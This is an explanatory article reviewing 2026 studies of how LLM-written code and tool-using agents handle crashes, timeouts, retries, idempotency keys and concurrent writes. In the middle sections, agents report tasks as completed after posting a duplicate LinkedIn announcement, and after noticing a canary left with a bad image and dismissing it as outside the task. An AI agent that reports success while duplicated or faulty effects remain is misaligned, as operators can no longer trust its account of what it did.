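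The researchers ran each solution normally to see whether it worked. They then crashed it just before each of its writes, at up to 40 points per solution, and reran it with the same inputs, as an operator would after a failed job. They did this in two transaction modes of Python's SQLite library. In the default mode, the library silently opens a transaction before the first write and keeps it open until the code commits. In autocommit mode, it saves every statement immediately unless the code opens a transaction itself. Autocommit is common, and Django, a popular Python web framework, uses it by default.

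One of the generated refund functions adds a credit of 50 to the customer's account, marks the order as refunded and commits. Suppose the server restarts after the credit is added but before the order is marked, and the function then runs again. The same code gives different results in the two modes. In the default mode, the credit is discarded with the hidden transaction, so after the second run the customer has been refunded once. In autocommit mode, the credit survives but the order still counts as paid, so the second run adds another 50 and the customer receives 100 in total.

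Of 1,092 working database solutions that never left data half-updated after a crash in the default mode, 54% failed in autocommit mode. The paper calls such code safe by accident. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Most of the working database code contained no transaction commands. Another 12% used a Python construction, `with conn:`, that looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode, and 73% of that code was safe only by accident. None of the solutions that explicitly began a transaction were safe only by accident.

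A hidden transaction can't undo a file change or an email. When the prompt did not mention crashes, a crash could leave an update half-finished in 8% of the working solutions to tasks that used only the database, even in the forgiving default mode. The figure rose to 60% for tasks that also had an outside effect and 68% for tasks that used only files. Two tasks closely resemble the attachment job. On the task of storing an upload as a file with a matching database row, all of the working solutions were unsafe. On the task of deleting an attachment and its row, 48% were. The test did not count a leftover file that no record pointed to as a failure, so the unsafe deletions could presumably leave a record pointing to a missing file.

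### Asking for crash safety

The researchers also added one sentence to the prompt to see whether it changed the code. The table shows the share of working database solutions that could leave the database half-updated if they crashed in autocommit mode. The researchers ran six of the models on their own hardware because they were small enough, and used online services for the other four, which were mostly larger and newer.

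| Sentence added to the task | Six local models | Four hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
| Data must stay consistent after a crash, and a rerun must be safe | 52% | 27% |

The hosted models acted on the warning about autocommit mode, but the local models kept writing code that relied on a transaction, even though they had just been told they would not get one. Explicitly asking for crash safety helped both groups. Among database solutions that looked safe in the default mode, it cut the share that was safe only by accident from 54% to 24%. It also reduced the share of working solutions that did something twice when rerun, from 18% to 0.3% for the hosted models but only from 33% to 29% for the local models.

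To test repair, Mahmud and colleagues gave each model the same 265 unsafe solutions, stated the requirement and reported that testing had found a failure. The hosted models fixed 85–98% at the first attempt and 95–99% after a second. The best local model reached 61%, and between 13% and 34% of the local models' repairs introduced a new kind of failure. Telling a model exactly which crash had broken the code raised the repair rate by only about three percentage points, so the models mostly needed to be told the requirement.

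These rates come from one language, one database and tasks the researchers chose, so they won't carry over exactly to other software. None of the four hosted models is its developer's strongest. But comparing the same solution in two modes is a strong design, because the difference can't come from the task, the prompt or the model.

### Generated code and live agents

Mahmud and colleagues tested model-written code that runs without further input from the model. When that code crashes, an operator or a scheduler restarts the same program, which can only do what the model wrote. A live agent can check the database before deciding how to continue, but it can also skip that check or choose a different action the second time. A restarted program won't do either, so the study doesn't measure how often live agents leave a system half-changed.

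The attachment script falls between the two. The model generates it in one go and the harness runs it, so its writes have all the weaknesses that the study found. If the script crashes, the agent might rerun it unchanged or write a second one that first checks which records have already moved. The agent can also test the script before using it, but a test in a forgiving mode would pass code that is safe only by accident. If the agent instead sends ungrouped statements straight to PostgreSQL, it gets no hidden transaction, so the autocommit results are the better guide.

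## Unclear results, retries and duplicated effects

Suppose an agent charges a customer $200 for an invoice and the request times out. The agent is still running, but it can't tell whether the charge went through. If it sends the charge again, the customer may pay twice. If it stops, the invoice may stay unpaid. It could send a refund to be safe, but Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that this is also risky. If the charge never went through, the refund gives away $200 the company never received.

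When databases share a transaction, its outcome can also be unknown, but they run a recovery procedure that eventually resolves it. An outside payment service runs no such procedure with the agent, so the outcome of a charge stays unknown unless the service offers a way to check it or to repeat the charge safely.

### Five faults and how to recover from them

The right response depends on what happened at the service, which the agent often can't see.

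| Fault | What the agent sees | What happened | Correct recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | A timeout | The charge went through, but the reply got lost | Check, find the charge and move on |
| Misleading server error | An internal server error (HTTP 500) | The charge went through | Check, find the charge and move on |
| Partial batch | A timeout on a request to charge ten customers | The service charged the first five | Check, then charge only the missing five |
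| Late commit | A timeout | The charge goes through later, for example after 90 seconds | Repeat the request with the same idempotency key, wait out the longest possible delay, or ask a person |
| Redelivery | Success | The service received the request twice and charged twice | Send a key with the first request; a later refund can only offset the damage |

The same timeout or server error can also occur when the charge never happened, and the agent then needs to send it again. An agent that never retried would avoid every duplicate in the first four rows but would leave some invoices unpaid. A fair test therefore has to include errors both with and without a completed charge.

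A late commit is harder to handle than a lost acknowledgement because the agent may check before the commit happens. Redelivery is harder still because the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

### How LIMBO works

Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure how agents handle these faults. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agent gets one of twelve kinds of task, such as billing two or three customers and notifying the finance department. The longest takes about ten writes across five services. The agent can use the services' own tools, wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or ask an on-call operator, who looks up what actually happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

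LIMBO then makes one chosen write go wrong in one of twelve ways. Four are timeouts: the request never runs, runs but the reply is lost, runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or runs after a delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Two are server errors, one where the write completed and one where it didn't. One failure leaves a batch half-finished, and another delivers a request twice. The last four (a brief outage, a long outage, a rate limit and a renamed field) produce errors that make it clear the write didn't happen.

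A ledger records every effect when it occurs and keeps the record even if the agent later undoes the effect. The grader compares the ledger with what the task required, without using a language model.

Li ran nine models from five companies in a minimal harness and also ran some of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI). The study covers 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at a task.

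The design depends on the agent being unable to guess from the error whether the write took effect. Li tested this by comparing matched pairs of episodes, one in which the timed-out write had taken effect and one in which it hadn't. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of the pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical episode, so the hidden outcome made no visible difference.

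### How often the models duplicated a write

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading server error | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit after 90 seconds | 56% | about 70% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The weaker models are GPT-5.4 Mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li excluded the ninth model, GPT-4.1, from the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

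The frontier models did well on lost acknowledgements because they nearly always checked before acting. Reluctance to retry doesn't explain the result, because when a request had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and made a duplicate in only 0.6%.

Agents that checked before retrying still duplicated actions when the first write took effect late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The post timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. The original went up 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, leaving two announcements, and the agent reported the task as completed.

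All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late write duplicated it. Nearly all of them were using a service whose listings lag behind its writes, and they waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error instead of from when the write took effect. Suppose a request to send an email times out after 30 seconds, the email goes out at 90 seconds, and it takes another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, at 210 seconds. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout checks the folder at 150 seconds, doesn't find the email, and sends it again.

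GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of late commits, while Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. In one episode with the same LinkedIn announcement and the same timeout, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of posting again. All eight models in the table duplicated between 74% and 75% of redelivered writes, since none of them had anything to react to. The remaining quarter of the writes were presumably harmless to repeat or already carried a key.

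The rates also depend on how many actions the test allows an agent. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a single decision after a timeout. In one of its supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in every one of 128 trials. In LIMBO, which allows up to 40 tool calls per episode, the same model duplicated 65% of late commits.

### Removing the words "exactly once"

Every task in LIMBO's main experiment ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Real users rarely write that. Li removed the sentence and reran the same episodes with six models.

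The duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check can resolve. Most of that increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. The rate also rose on late commits, from 58% to 71%, but hardly changed on redelivery (74% to 75%).

An operator can therefore prevent some duplicates by adding one sentence to the prompt, particularly with a cheaper model. This also means the 0.5% figure for lost acknowledgements comes from favourable conditions. Agents didn't seem to be more careful when the stakes were higher. They re-sent an email or a comment without checking in 9.6% of episodes and repeated a reversible write without checking in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

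### Model, harness or tool contract?

To find out which part of the system determines whether a write is duplicated, Li fitted a statistical model that predicts which episodes contain a duplicate, then divided the model's predictive power among the factors.

| Factor | Faults that an immediate check resolves | Faults that it can't resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
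| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

The first column groups lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and partial batches, and the second groups late commits and redelivery. In a separate experiment with the production harnesses, the harness accounted for 3% of the explained variance in the first group and none in the second.

These shares depend on what Li put into the experiment. When a test includes only strong models, the choice of model explains less of the variation. In the harness experiment, which used only frontier models, the model's share of the first group fell to 39%. Li also split the faults into two groups after planning the study. The original analysis combined all the faults and attributed 36% of the variation to the contract and 9% to the model. The split is still reasonable because there is a clear mechanical difference between faults that a check can reveal and faults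 that it can't.

The small share for the harness also needs a caveat, because Li gave every harness the same opening instructions and restricted it to LIMBO's tools where possible, which removed some of the differences between harnesses. In another experiment, Li showed that a harness can do a lot of harm by retrying failed calls without telling the model.

### Hidden retries

Li tested the automatic retries built into many programming libraries by adding them between four of the models and the services, allowing up to three per call. Exactly-once success in the faulted episodes fell from 72% to 50%.

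The library retries the call before the model sees an error. If the first charge went through but the reply was lost, the library sends a second charge and passes only the success message to the model. A model that would have checked for the first charge after an error therefore doesn't check. The three production harnesses evidently didn't retry these calls this way, since their frontier models made almost no duplicates after a lost acknowledgement.

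Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *UndoBench*, a separate benchmark of simulated business tasks. They ran two small Llama models with a rule that retried a failed call up to three times. When the service had carried out the write but its acknowledgement was lost, 53% of the trials produced a duplicate. The rate varied widely between services. A database migration never ran twice, because the database had a uniqueness rule that rejected the second attempt.

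Automatic retries do no harm to idempotent writes. The trouble comes from applying the same retry setting to a charge or an email.

### A check that can mislead

In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated writes more often when the service gave them a way to check whether a write had taken effect. After a fault in which the write had taken effect or was about to, they duplicated 31% of non-idempotent writes when the check lagged behind, 28% when it was up to date, and 13% when there was no check.

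Agents that had no way to check whether a write had succeeded asked the operator, who knew the answer, in 87% of cases. Agents that had a check used it and trusted an empty result, even though the write might still be on its way or not yet visible. To isolate the effect of this lag, Li looked only at cases where the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before resending. The duplicate rate was 13.4% with a lagging check and 0.8% with an up-to-date one.

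This doesn't mean that developers should remove the check. The 13% comes from a narrow case, because only one write in LIMBO, a post to the social network X, had no check. It also depends on an operator who always knows the truth, and a real on-call engineer may have to search the same lagging list. An agent should instead treat an empty result from a lagging service as "unknown" and, if the write can't be repeated safely, ask someone.

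### Verify-before-retry

A harness can enforce the check instead of leaving it to the model. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a wrapper that does this. After an unclear result, the wrapper looks for the intended effect and classifies it as present, absent or unknown. It resends the write only if the effect is classified as absent.

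The wrapper was tested with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. One task was to activate a customer and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. In 300 runs, the wrapper was compared with an agent that retried directly, at three levels of injected faults.

| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, direct retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
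|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 76% | 20% |

At the high level, the wrapper also raised the success rate on customer activation from 64% to 100%.

The comparison probably overstates what an ordinary agent would gain, because Mansoor and colleagues instructed the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A wrapper that checks adds little when the model already checks for itself. Li tried the same kind of wrapper with four models that were free to check, and exactly-once success fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol and from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code.

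Mansoor and colleagues also ran a version that checked but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%. The full wrapper succeeded in about 72%, with duplicates in 28%, and the agent that retried directly succeeded in 58%, with duplicates in 42%. The difference between the full wrapper and the check-only version may be due to chance, but most of the benefit evidently came from the check. Retrying can complete the write, but it can also duplicate it.

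Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) tested five models on software engineering tasks, using pairs of identical timeouts in which the write had happened in one case but not the other. According to Li's summary, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Li used the same paired design in LIMBO, but most of its services have some form of check and an operator is on call. This may explain part of the gap between Sun's result and the 0.5% in LIMBO, though the models also differ.

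Li also tested a more elaborate safety layer, called the guard. The guard attaches idempotency keys where a service accepts them, checks before any repeat, and checks again after the documented lag. If it can't check a write that is unsafe to repeat, it blocks the repeat and prompts the agent to escalate. It also reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the guard, MAI-Code's exactly-once success rose from 59% to 76%.

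For GPT-6 Sol, however, the guard raised the duplicate rate for late commits from 50% to 71%. The guard's message said that the guard would verify the outcome before any retry. After receiving this message, the model retried more often and asked the operator in only 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%. The guard couldn't detect requests still in transit either, so more late commits were duplicated.

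### Why checking alone can't guarantee exactly-once

Li proved that every strategy based only on checking has this weakness, however careful the agent is. The proof works by comparing two situations that look the same to the agent.

Suppose the payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request for good, or the request may be stuck in a queue and take effect at 90 seconds.

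| Time | The request is lost | The request is late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent sends the charge | The agent sends the charge |
| 30 seconds | Timeout | Timeout |
| 40 seconds | The list of charges is empty | The list of charges is empty |
| 45 seconds | The agent charges again, successfully | The agent charges again, successfully |
| 90 seconds | Nothing happens | The original charge takes effect |
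| Result | One charge | Two charges |

The proof has four steps:

1. If the request is lost, only another charge can complete the task. An agent that always completes the task must therefore send one at some point, here at 45 seconds.
2. Until 90 seconds, every error and every check gives the same result in both situations.
3. The agent bases its decisions only on what it has seen, so it also sends the second charge at 45 seconds when the original is late.
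4. The original then takes effect, and the customer pays twice.

An agent that waited until 120 seconds would see the late charge and avoid charging again, but it would still charge twice if the request took ten minutes. Any agent that always completes the task within a fixed time will charge twice if a request is delayed long enough. If the list of charges lags, the agent also has to wait for it to catch up.

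A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it has no information that shows whether the charge went through. If it refuses to retry, a charge that didn't go through will never be made. Trofimov and Novikov add that the agent's other options can also go wrong. If it assumes that the charge succeeded, the charge may remain undone, and if it issues a refund, it may pay back money that nobody took.

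A known limit on the delay solves the problem. Suppose the service guarantees that a request takes effect within two minutes or not at all, and its list lags by one minute. The agent can then trust the list three minutes after sending the request. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

### Why a stable key works

An idempotency key makes it safe for the agent to retry, whatever happened to the first request. Suppose the agent labels the charge "invoice-1042" and sends the same label with the retry. In the timeline above, the retry arrives at 45 seconds, and the service charges the customer and records the label. When the original arrives at 90 seconds, the service finds the label already recorded and returns the earlier result without charging again. If the original arrives first, the retry has no effect. Nor does a redelivered copy, because it carries the same label.

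Li's second proof shows that there is exactly one charge, whatever happened to the first request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once, so there can't be two charges. The agent keeps sending the request until it gets an acknowledgement, so there is at least one.

The label has to stay the same on a retry. If the agent sends the retry as "invoice-1042-retry1", the service treats the requests as two different charges and carries out both. Liu and colleagues work out what happens when an agent's request times out and the agent then checks for the charge and finds nothing. The table shows how many times the customer is charged.

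| Agent's choice | The original never ran | The original is still on its way | The original ran, but the check is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a changed key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key produces the right number of effects every time. A retry with a changed key can also do so by luck, so a test that checks only the final result can reward a bad decision. Liu and colleagues therefore count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the original request ended without taking effect and can't take effect later.

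### Do agents use keys properly?

In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. Li ran four models on a second version in which all eleven do. Agents attached keys in 98% of the faulted episodes without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% on late commits and from 74% to 7% on redelivery. The size of the drop depends on Li's choice to let so few writes accept keys in the standard version, but the two versions were otherwise the same.

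The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents resent a late write with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both produced duplicates. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

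In one test, Liu and colleagues found that a misleading label can make a model abandon a good key. They gave three OpenAI models the original key, the rules for using it, and a second key that offered no protection. When the prompt labeled the second key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11, and declined to retry in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna used the original in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test used only four tasks and had the models' reasoning turned off, so it may not reflect how Luna behaves in normal use. Still, an agent's history can easily contain keys from other requests, and a harness that manages the keys itself avoids the confusion.

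Sah and colleagues computed each idempotency key from the task, the tool and its arguments, so an identical retry got an identical key. This method would also treat two legitimate charges as one if they had the same amount and description. Mansoor and colleagues include a time period in the calculation, which allows the same charge again in a later period. But if the key is recomputed for a retry after the period has changed, the retry gets a new key and can duplicate the charge. Using an invoice number as the key avoids both problems, as long as each invoice should lead to only one charge.

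### Where keys stop working

An agent can attach a key to any request, but the key prevents duplicates only if the service recognises it. In Sah and colleagues' main test, just three of the twelve services recognised the keys. Those three had no duplicates, but the overall duplicate rate fell only from 53% to 45%.

They later ran two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on the same tasks and made all twelve services recognise keys. Among trials where the model could do the task when no fault occurred, the share that recovered from a lost acknowledgement rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses before the first tool call.

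Keys also expire. Under the rules Liu and colleagues gave their models, the service stores a key for 24 hours. If an agent resumes a job two days after an outage and resends a charge with the correct key, the service may treat the charge as new.

A key for each call may also fail to repair an operation that stopped halfway. Li's proof assumes that when an agent repeats an interrupted batch with the same key, the service continues from where it stopped. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step operations, including a database migration and a large file upload, on services that did not resume this way. Recovery with per-call keys failed in all 315 trials where the model could otherwise do the task. Checking what had already been done before retrying led to recovery in 26% of trials, all in one cloud deployment where the agent could see what already existed and continue from there. In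 the Git task, the interruption left a lock file that blocked further commands, and the recovery method could not remove it.

### Waiting an hour compared with sending a key

Without idempotency keys, an agent can only wait and then check whether the write took effect. Li measured how well this works by using harness rules that delay a retry for a set time, then check, and resend the write only if its effect is still missing.

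When every late write took effect after exactly 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes had an exactly-once success rate of 99%, and episodes took an average of 3.8 simulated minutes. Agents with keys and the guard reached 93%, because they didn't always handle the keys correctly. Waiting is a good solution if a service documents a short limit on its delays.

Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours.

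| Method | Exactly-once success | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, plus the guard | 94% | 1.5 minutes |
| Perfect knowledge of when each write will take effect | 99% | 19.5 minutes |

Waiting an hour was long enough in 82% of the cases. In the rest, every agent that resent the write made a duplicate. An agent with a key can resend the request immediately, even if the original is still on its way.

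The percentages depend on Li's choice of delays, which gave equal weight to each doubling between 40 seconds and two hours. Real services may rarely take that long, in which case a five-minute wait would do much better. An agent that knew no delay exceeded two hours could have waited them all out, but that would have taken even longer. Li also simulated the services, though with rules based on those of real ones. Neither limitation affects the proofs, which hold for any service that meets their assumptions.

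Waiting also doesn't prevent duplicates caused by redelivery. Li tested an ideal client that could see every request still in transit, on the standard version of LIMBO, which has few keys. Across all the faults, the client achieved exactly-once success only 87% of the time. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivered writes that accepted no key, and an agent can't prevent those.

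### What tools tell agents about retries

An agent must know what a tool allows to choose the right recovery. The Model Context Protocol lets developers attach four optional hints to a tool. One, `idempotentHint`, indicates that repeating a call is safe.

Trofimov and Novikov explain that this isn't enough, because the hint is only advisory and the protocol doesn't supply an idempotency key. A tool that accepts a key can list it among its inputs, but there is no standard hint for this, so each agent or harness has to learn how each tool works. The hints also don't cover how to look up the outcome of a call or how to undo it.

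A newer, experimental feature of the protocol, called tasks, gives the caller a reference number for checking an operation's progress. This helps if the connection breaks during a long job. But the reply containing the reference number can also get lost, and then the agent can't tell whether the operation started.

Many tools don't have even the basic hints. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers listed in the protocol's official registry and found at least one hint on 74% of them. But one publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the figure was 53%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) also reports many tools without hints: 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample of 195 working servers had none. Neither study established whether the hints were accurate, and a tool may handle repeated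 requests safely even if it has no hint indicating this.

Better labels might not change much by themselves. When Li added an explicit warning to every non-idempotent write in LIMBO, the duplicate rate went from 22% to 24%. Removing the descriptions of how far each check lags behind had a larger effect, raising the rate from 22% to 34%. Li recommends that the protocol add a standard field for idempotency keys, a declared way to check each write, and documented limits on delays.

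## Several agents, outdated readings and repeated work

Retries duplicate a write because an agent can't tell whether its first request succeeded. When several agents share a system, the result can be wrong even when every request succeeds and every reply arrives. No agent gets an error message, so none has a reason to check.

### A lost update

Suppose a shop has 10 lamps and keeps the number in a database. Two agents process orders, and each has just sold 3 lamps.

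| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Stock in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 5 seconds | | Reads 10 | 10 |
| 60 seconds | Writes 10 − 3 = 7 | | 7 |
| 65 seconds | | Writes 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 |

The shop has 4 lamps left, but the database shows 7. Agent B's write erased agent A's, an error engineers call a lost update. The shop may now accept orders for 3 lamps it doesn't have. An idempotency key wouldn't help, because these are two legitimate writes, not one write sent twice. In a small test reported in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry under a last-write-wins rule, and writes silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

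For simple arithmetic, the agents can tell the database to subtract 3 from the current stock instead of setting it to 7. The database then applies both subtractions and ends at 4. But if an agent retries after a timeout, the database can subtract the same 3 lamps twice. Subtracting also doesn't help if an agent has used the old number to make a decision, such as promising a customer 8 lamps.

### Conditional writes

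A conditional write prevents a lost update if its condition is that the record is still the version the agent read. Suppose each row in the database has a version number that goes up with every write, and both agents read the stock at version 17. Each sends this command:

```
UPDATE items SET stock = 7, version = 18
WHERE id = 'lamp' AND version = 17;
```

Agent A's command finds version 17 and changes the row. When agent B's command runs, the row is at version 18, so nothing matches and PostgreSQL reports that it updated 0 rows. PostgreSQL doesn't treat this as an error, so the harness has to check the row count, or agent B will assume that it recorded the sale.

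S3 offers the same protection for a file. When an agent reads the file, S3 returns it with an ETag, a label that identifies the file's contents. When the agent uploads a new version, it sends the ETag back in the `If-Match` header, and S3 rejects the upload if the file has changed since the agent read it. The condition covers the whole file, so if all the shop's stock is in one file, a change to the number of chairs also blocks the lamp sale.

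After a refusal, agent B has to read the record again and recalculate the value. It finds 7 lamps at version 18, subtracts 3 and writes 4. If it only updated the version number in its old command, it would write 7 again and erase agent A's sale from the record. It also has to reconsider whether to act, since other sales might have left only 2 lamps. If the refusal follows a timeout, the agent's own first attempt may have succeeded and raised the version number.

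### Why long reasoning widens the gap

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model reasons for seconds or minutes between reading and writing, while the tool calls themselves usually take milliseconds. Suppose other users change a record at random, once every ten minutes on average. If a conventional program reads the record and writes to it within 10 milliseconds, the chance that someone changes it in between is about 1 in 60,000. If an agent thinks for a minute between reading and writing, the chance is almost 10%.

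*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with scripted agents on a PostgreSQL database that sixteen other writers were changing. When the agents paused for 0.05 seconds before an unchecked write, another writer changed the relevant data first in about 10% of attempts, and 2.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. With a pause of 0.3 seconds, these figures rose to about 70% and 24%. Each writer made about 20 changes per second, so this database was much busier than most, but real agents also pause for much longer than 0.3 seconds.

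The old reading also stays in the agent's history. The agent will base every later decision on this outdated value unless it reads the record again or is notified of the change.

### Conflicts between different records

Agents can also conflict without writing to the same record. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (the packaged program that a service runs). Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the good image. Agent B had to prepare a canary (a copy that would later take a small share of live traffic to test a release) for one of the three services.

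Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. Agent B then read the bad image at 4.5 seconds and created a canary with it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Agent A saw this in a final check but decided that it was outside the task. The canary wasn't running yet, so it set off no alarm.

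If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the good image. A version check on agent B's reading wouldn't have stopped the write, because the reading was still current when agent B created the canary.

The researchers replayed this case with several methods of coordination:

| Method | Time | Final image on the canary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Good |
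| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Bad |
| Locks: an agent reserves what it reads and writes | 53.1 seconds | Good |
| Restart an agent if something it read has changed | 63.7 seconds | Good |
| CoAgent: notify the agent, which repairs its own work | 32.8 seconds | Good |

With locks, the agents deadlocked because both had reserved much of the cluster for reading, and each then needed to write to something the other had reserved. The system had to cancel and restart agent B's work. CoAgent instead notified agent B that the image had changed, and agent B replaced only the canary's image. CoAgent can also undo writes that happened in the wrong order, but it can't undo an email or a payment, so it delays these actions until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

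Across ten such pairs of tasks, with ten trials each, uncoordinated agents reached a correct result 13% of the time. With locks, agents were 4% faster than when they worked one after the other. Restarting made them slower and used 83% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). With CoAgent, agents were 1.4 times as fast as when they worked one after the other, and used 15% more tokens. In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notice and wrongly judged that it didn't matter.

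The researchers designed every pair to conflict and used one inexpensive model, so the 13% doesn't measure how often agents conflict in everyday work. The canary failure doesn't depend on a weak model, though, because each agent acted sensibly on what it had read.

### Which changes should stop a write?

A version check can also be too strict. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it for general use. The promotion becomes unsafe if the validation result changes to "failed", but not if someone only updates an audit number on the same record. The version number changes in both cases, so the check blocks the promotion either way.

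The study compares three commit guards, which are checks made at the moment of the write:

| What changed | Global guard: has anything changed? | Version guard: has this record changed? | Condition guard: is the action still allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot failed validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updated its audit number | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone added a monitoring note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

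The condition guard makes the safety requirements part of the write. The database promotes the snapshot only if validation has passed, nobody has promoted it yet, the policy allows the promotion and the data is intact.

Zheng and colleagues tested sixteen operations, including restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. In a simulator, they applied each guard to the same 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models. They then built the operations in PostgreSQL, scripted the correct actions and had another program change the data just before each write. They tested each guard on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 cases with no change.

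| Guard | Unsafe writes, PostgreSQL | Writes blocked after a harmless change, PostgreSQL | Safe completion, PostgreSQL | Safe completion, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 34.1% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 73.3% |

The condition guard scores higher on safe completion than writing without a guard because the measure includes cases in which the other program had already produced the desired result. In the simulator, all three guards prevented every unsafe write, while the unsafe-write rate without a guard was 39.3%.

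The 80% follows from the design of the test, because four out of five harmless changes were to the record itself. In a real system, how often a version guard blocks actions unnecessarily depends on how often people make irrelevant changes to the same record. When the researchers let sixteen writers make changes at random times, unnecessary blocks by the version guard rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

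An agent can also reread the record and then write without a condition. This was no safer than having no guard when the record changed between the second read and the write, but with randomly timed changes it led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Rereading immediately before the write therefore removes most of the risk, and adding a condition to the write removes the rest.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

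The condition guard checks only the requirements that a developer has specified. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and it let all of them through in every trial. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record but missed the two that changed only another table, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete.

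A check for references stopped the deletion if the reference was already in the database. The check failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still adding a reference, because the new reference wasn't yet visible to it. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record before starting. Every program that adds references then has to lock the record first too.

In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for refunds. For example, an agent might propose an £80 refund when the limit is £100. The refund can still go out if the limit has since fallen to £90, but not if the limit has fallen to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund. Their system made the right decision in all 210,000 test runs. But the same developers specified both the conditions and the right decisions, so the result is little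 evidence that they didn't forget a requirement.

### Agents that ignore a refusal

Zheng and colleagues also tested a version guard that relied on the model to repeat the version number it had read. Across the three models, the guard let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the record had just been updated to that version, so an unsafe write passed the check. The guard let through no unsafe writes in the same test when the harness stored the number itself.

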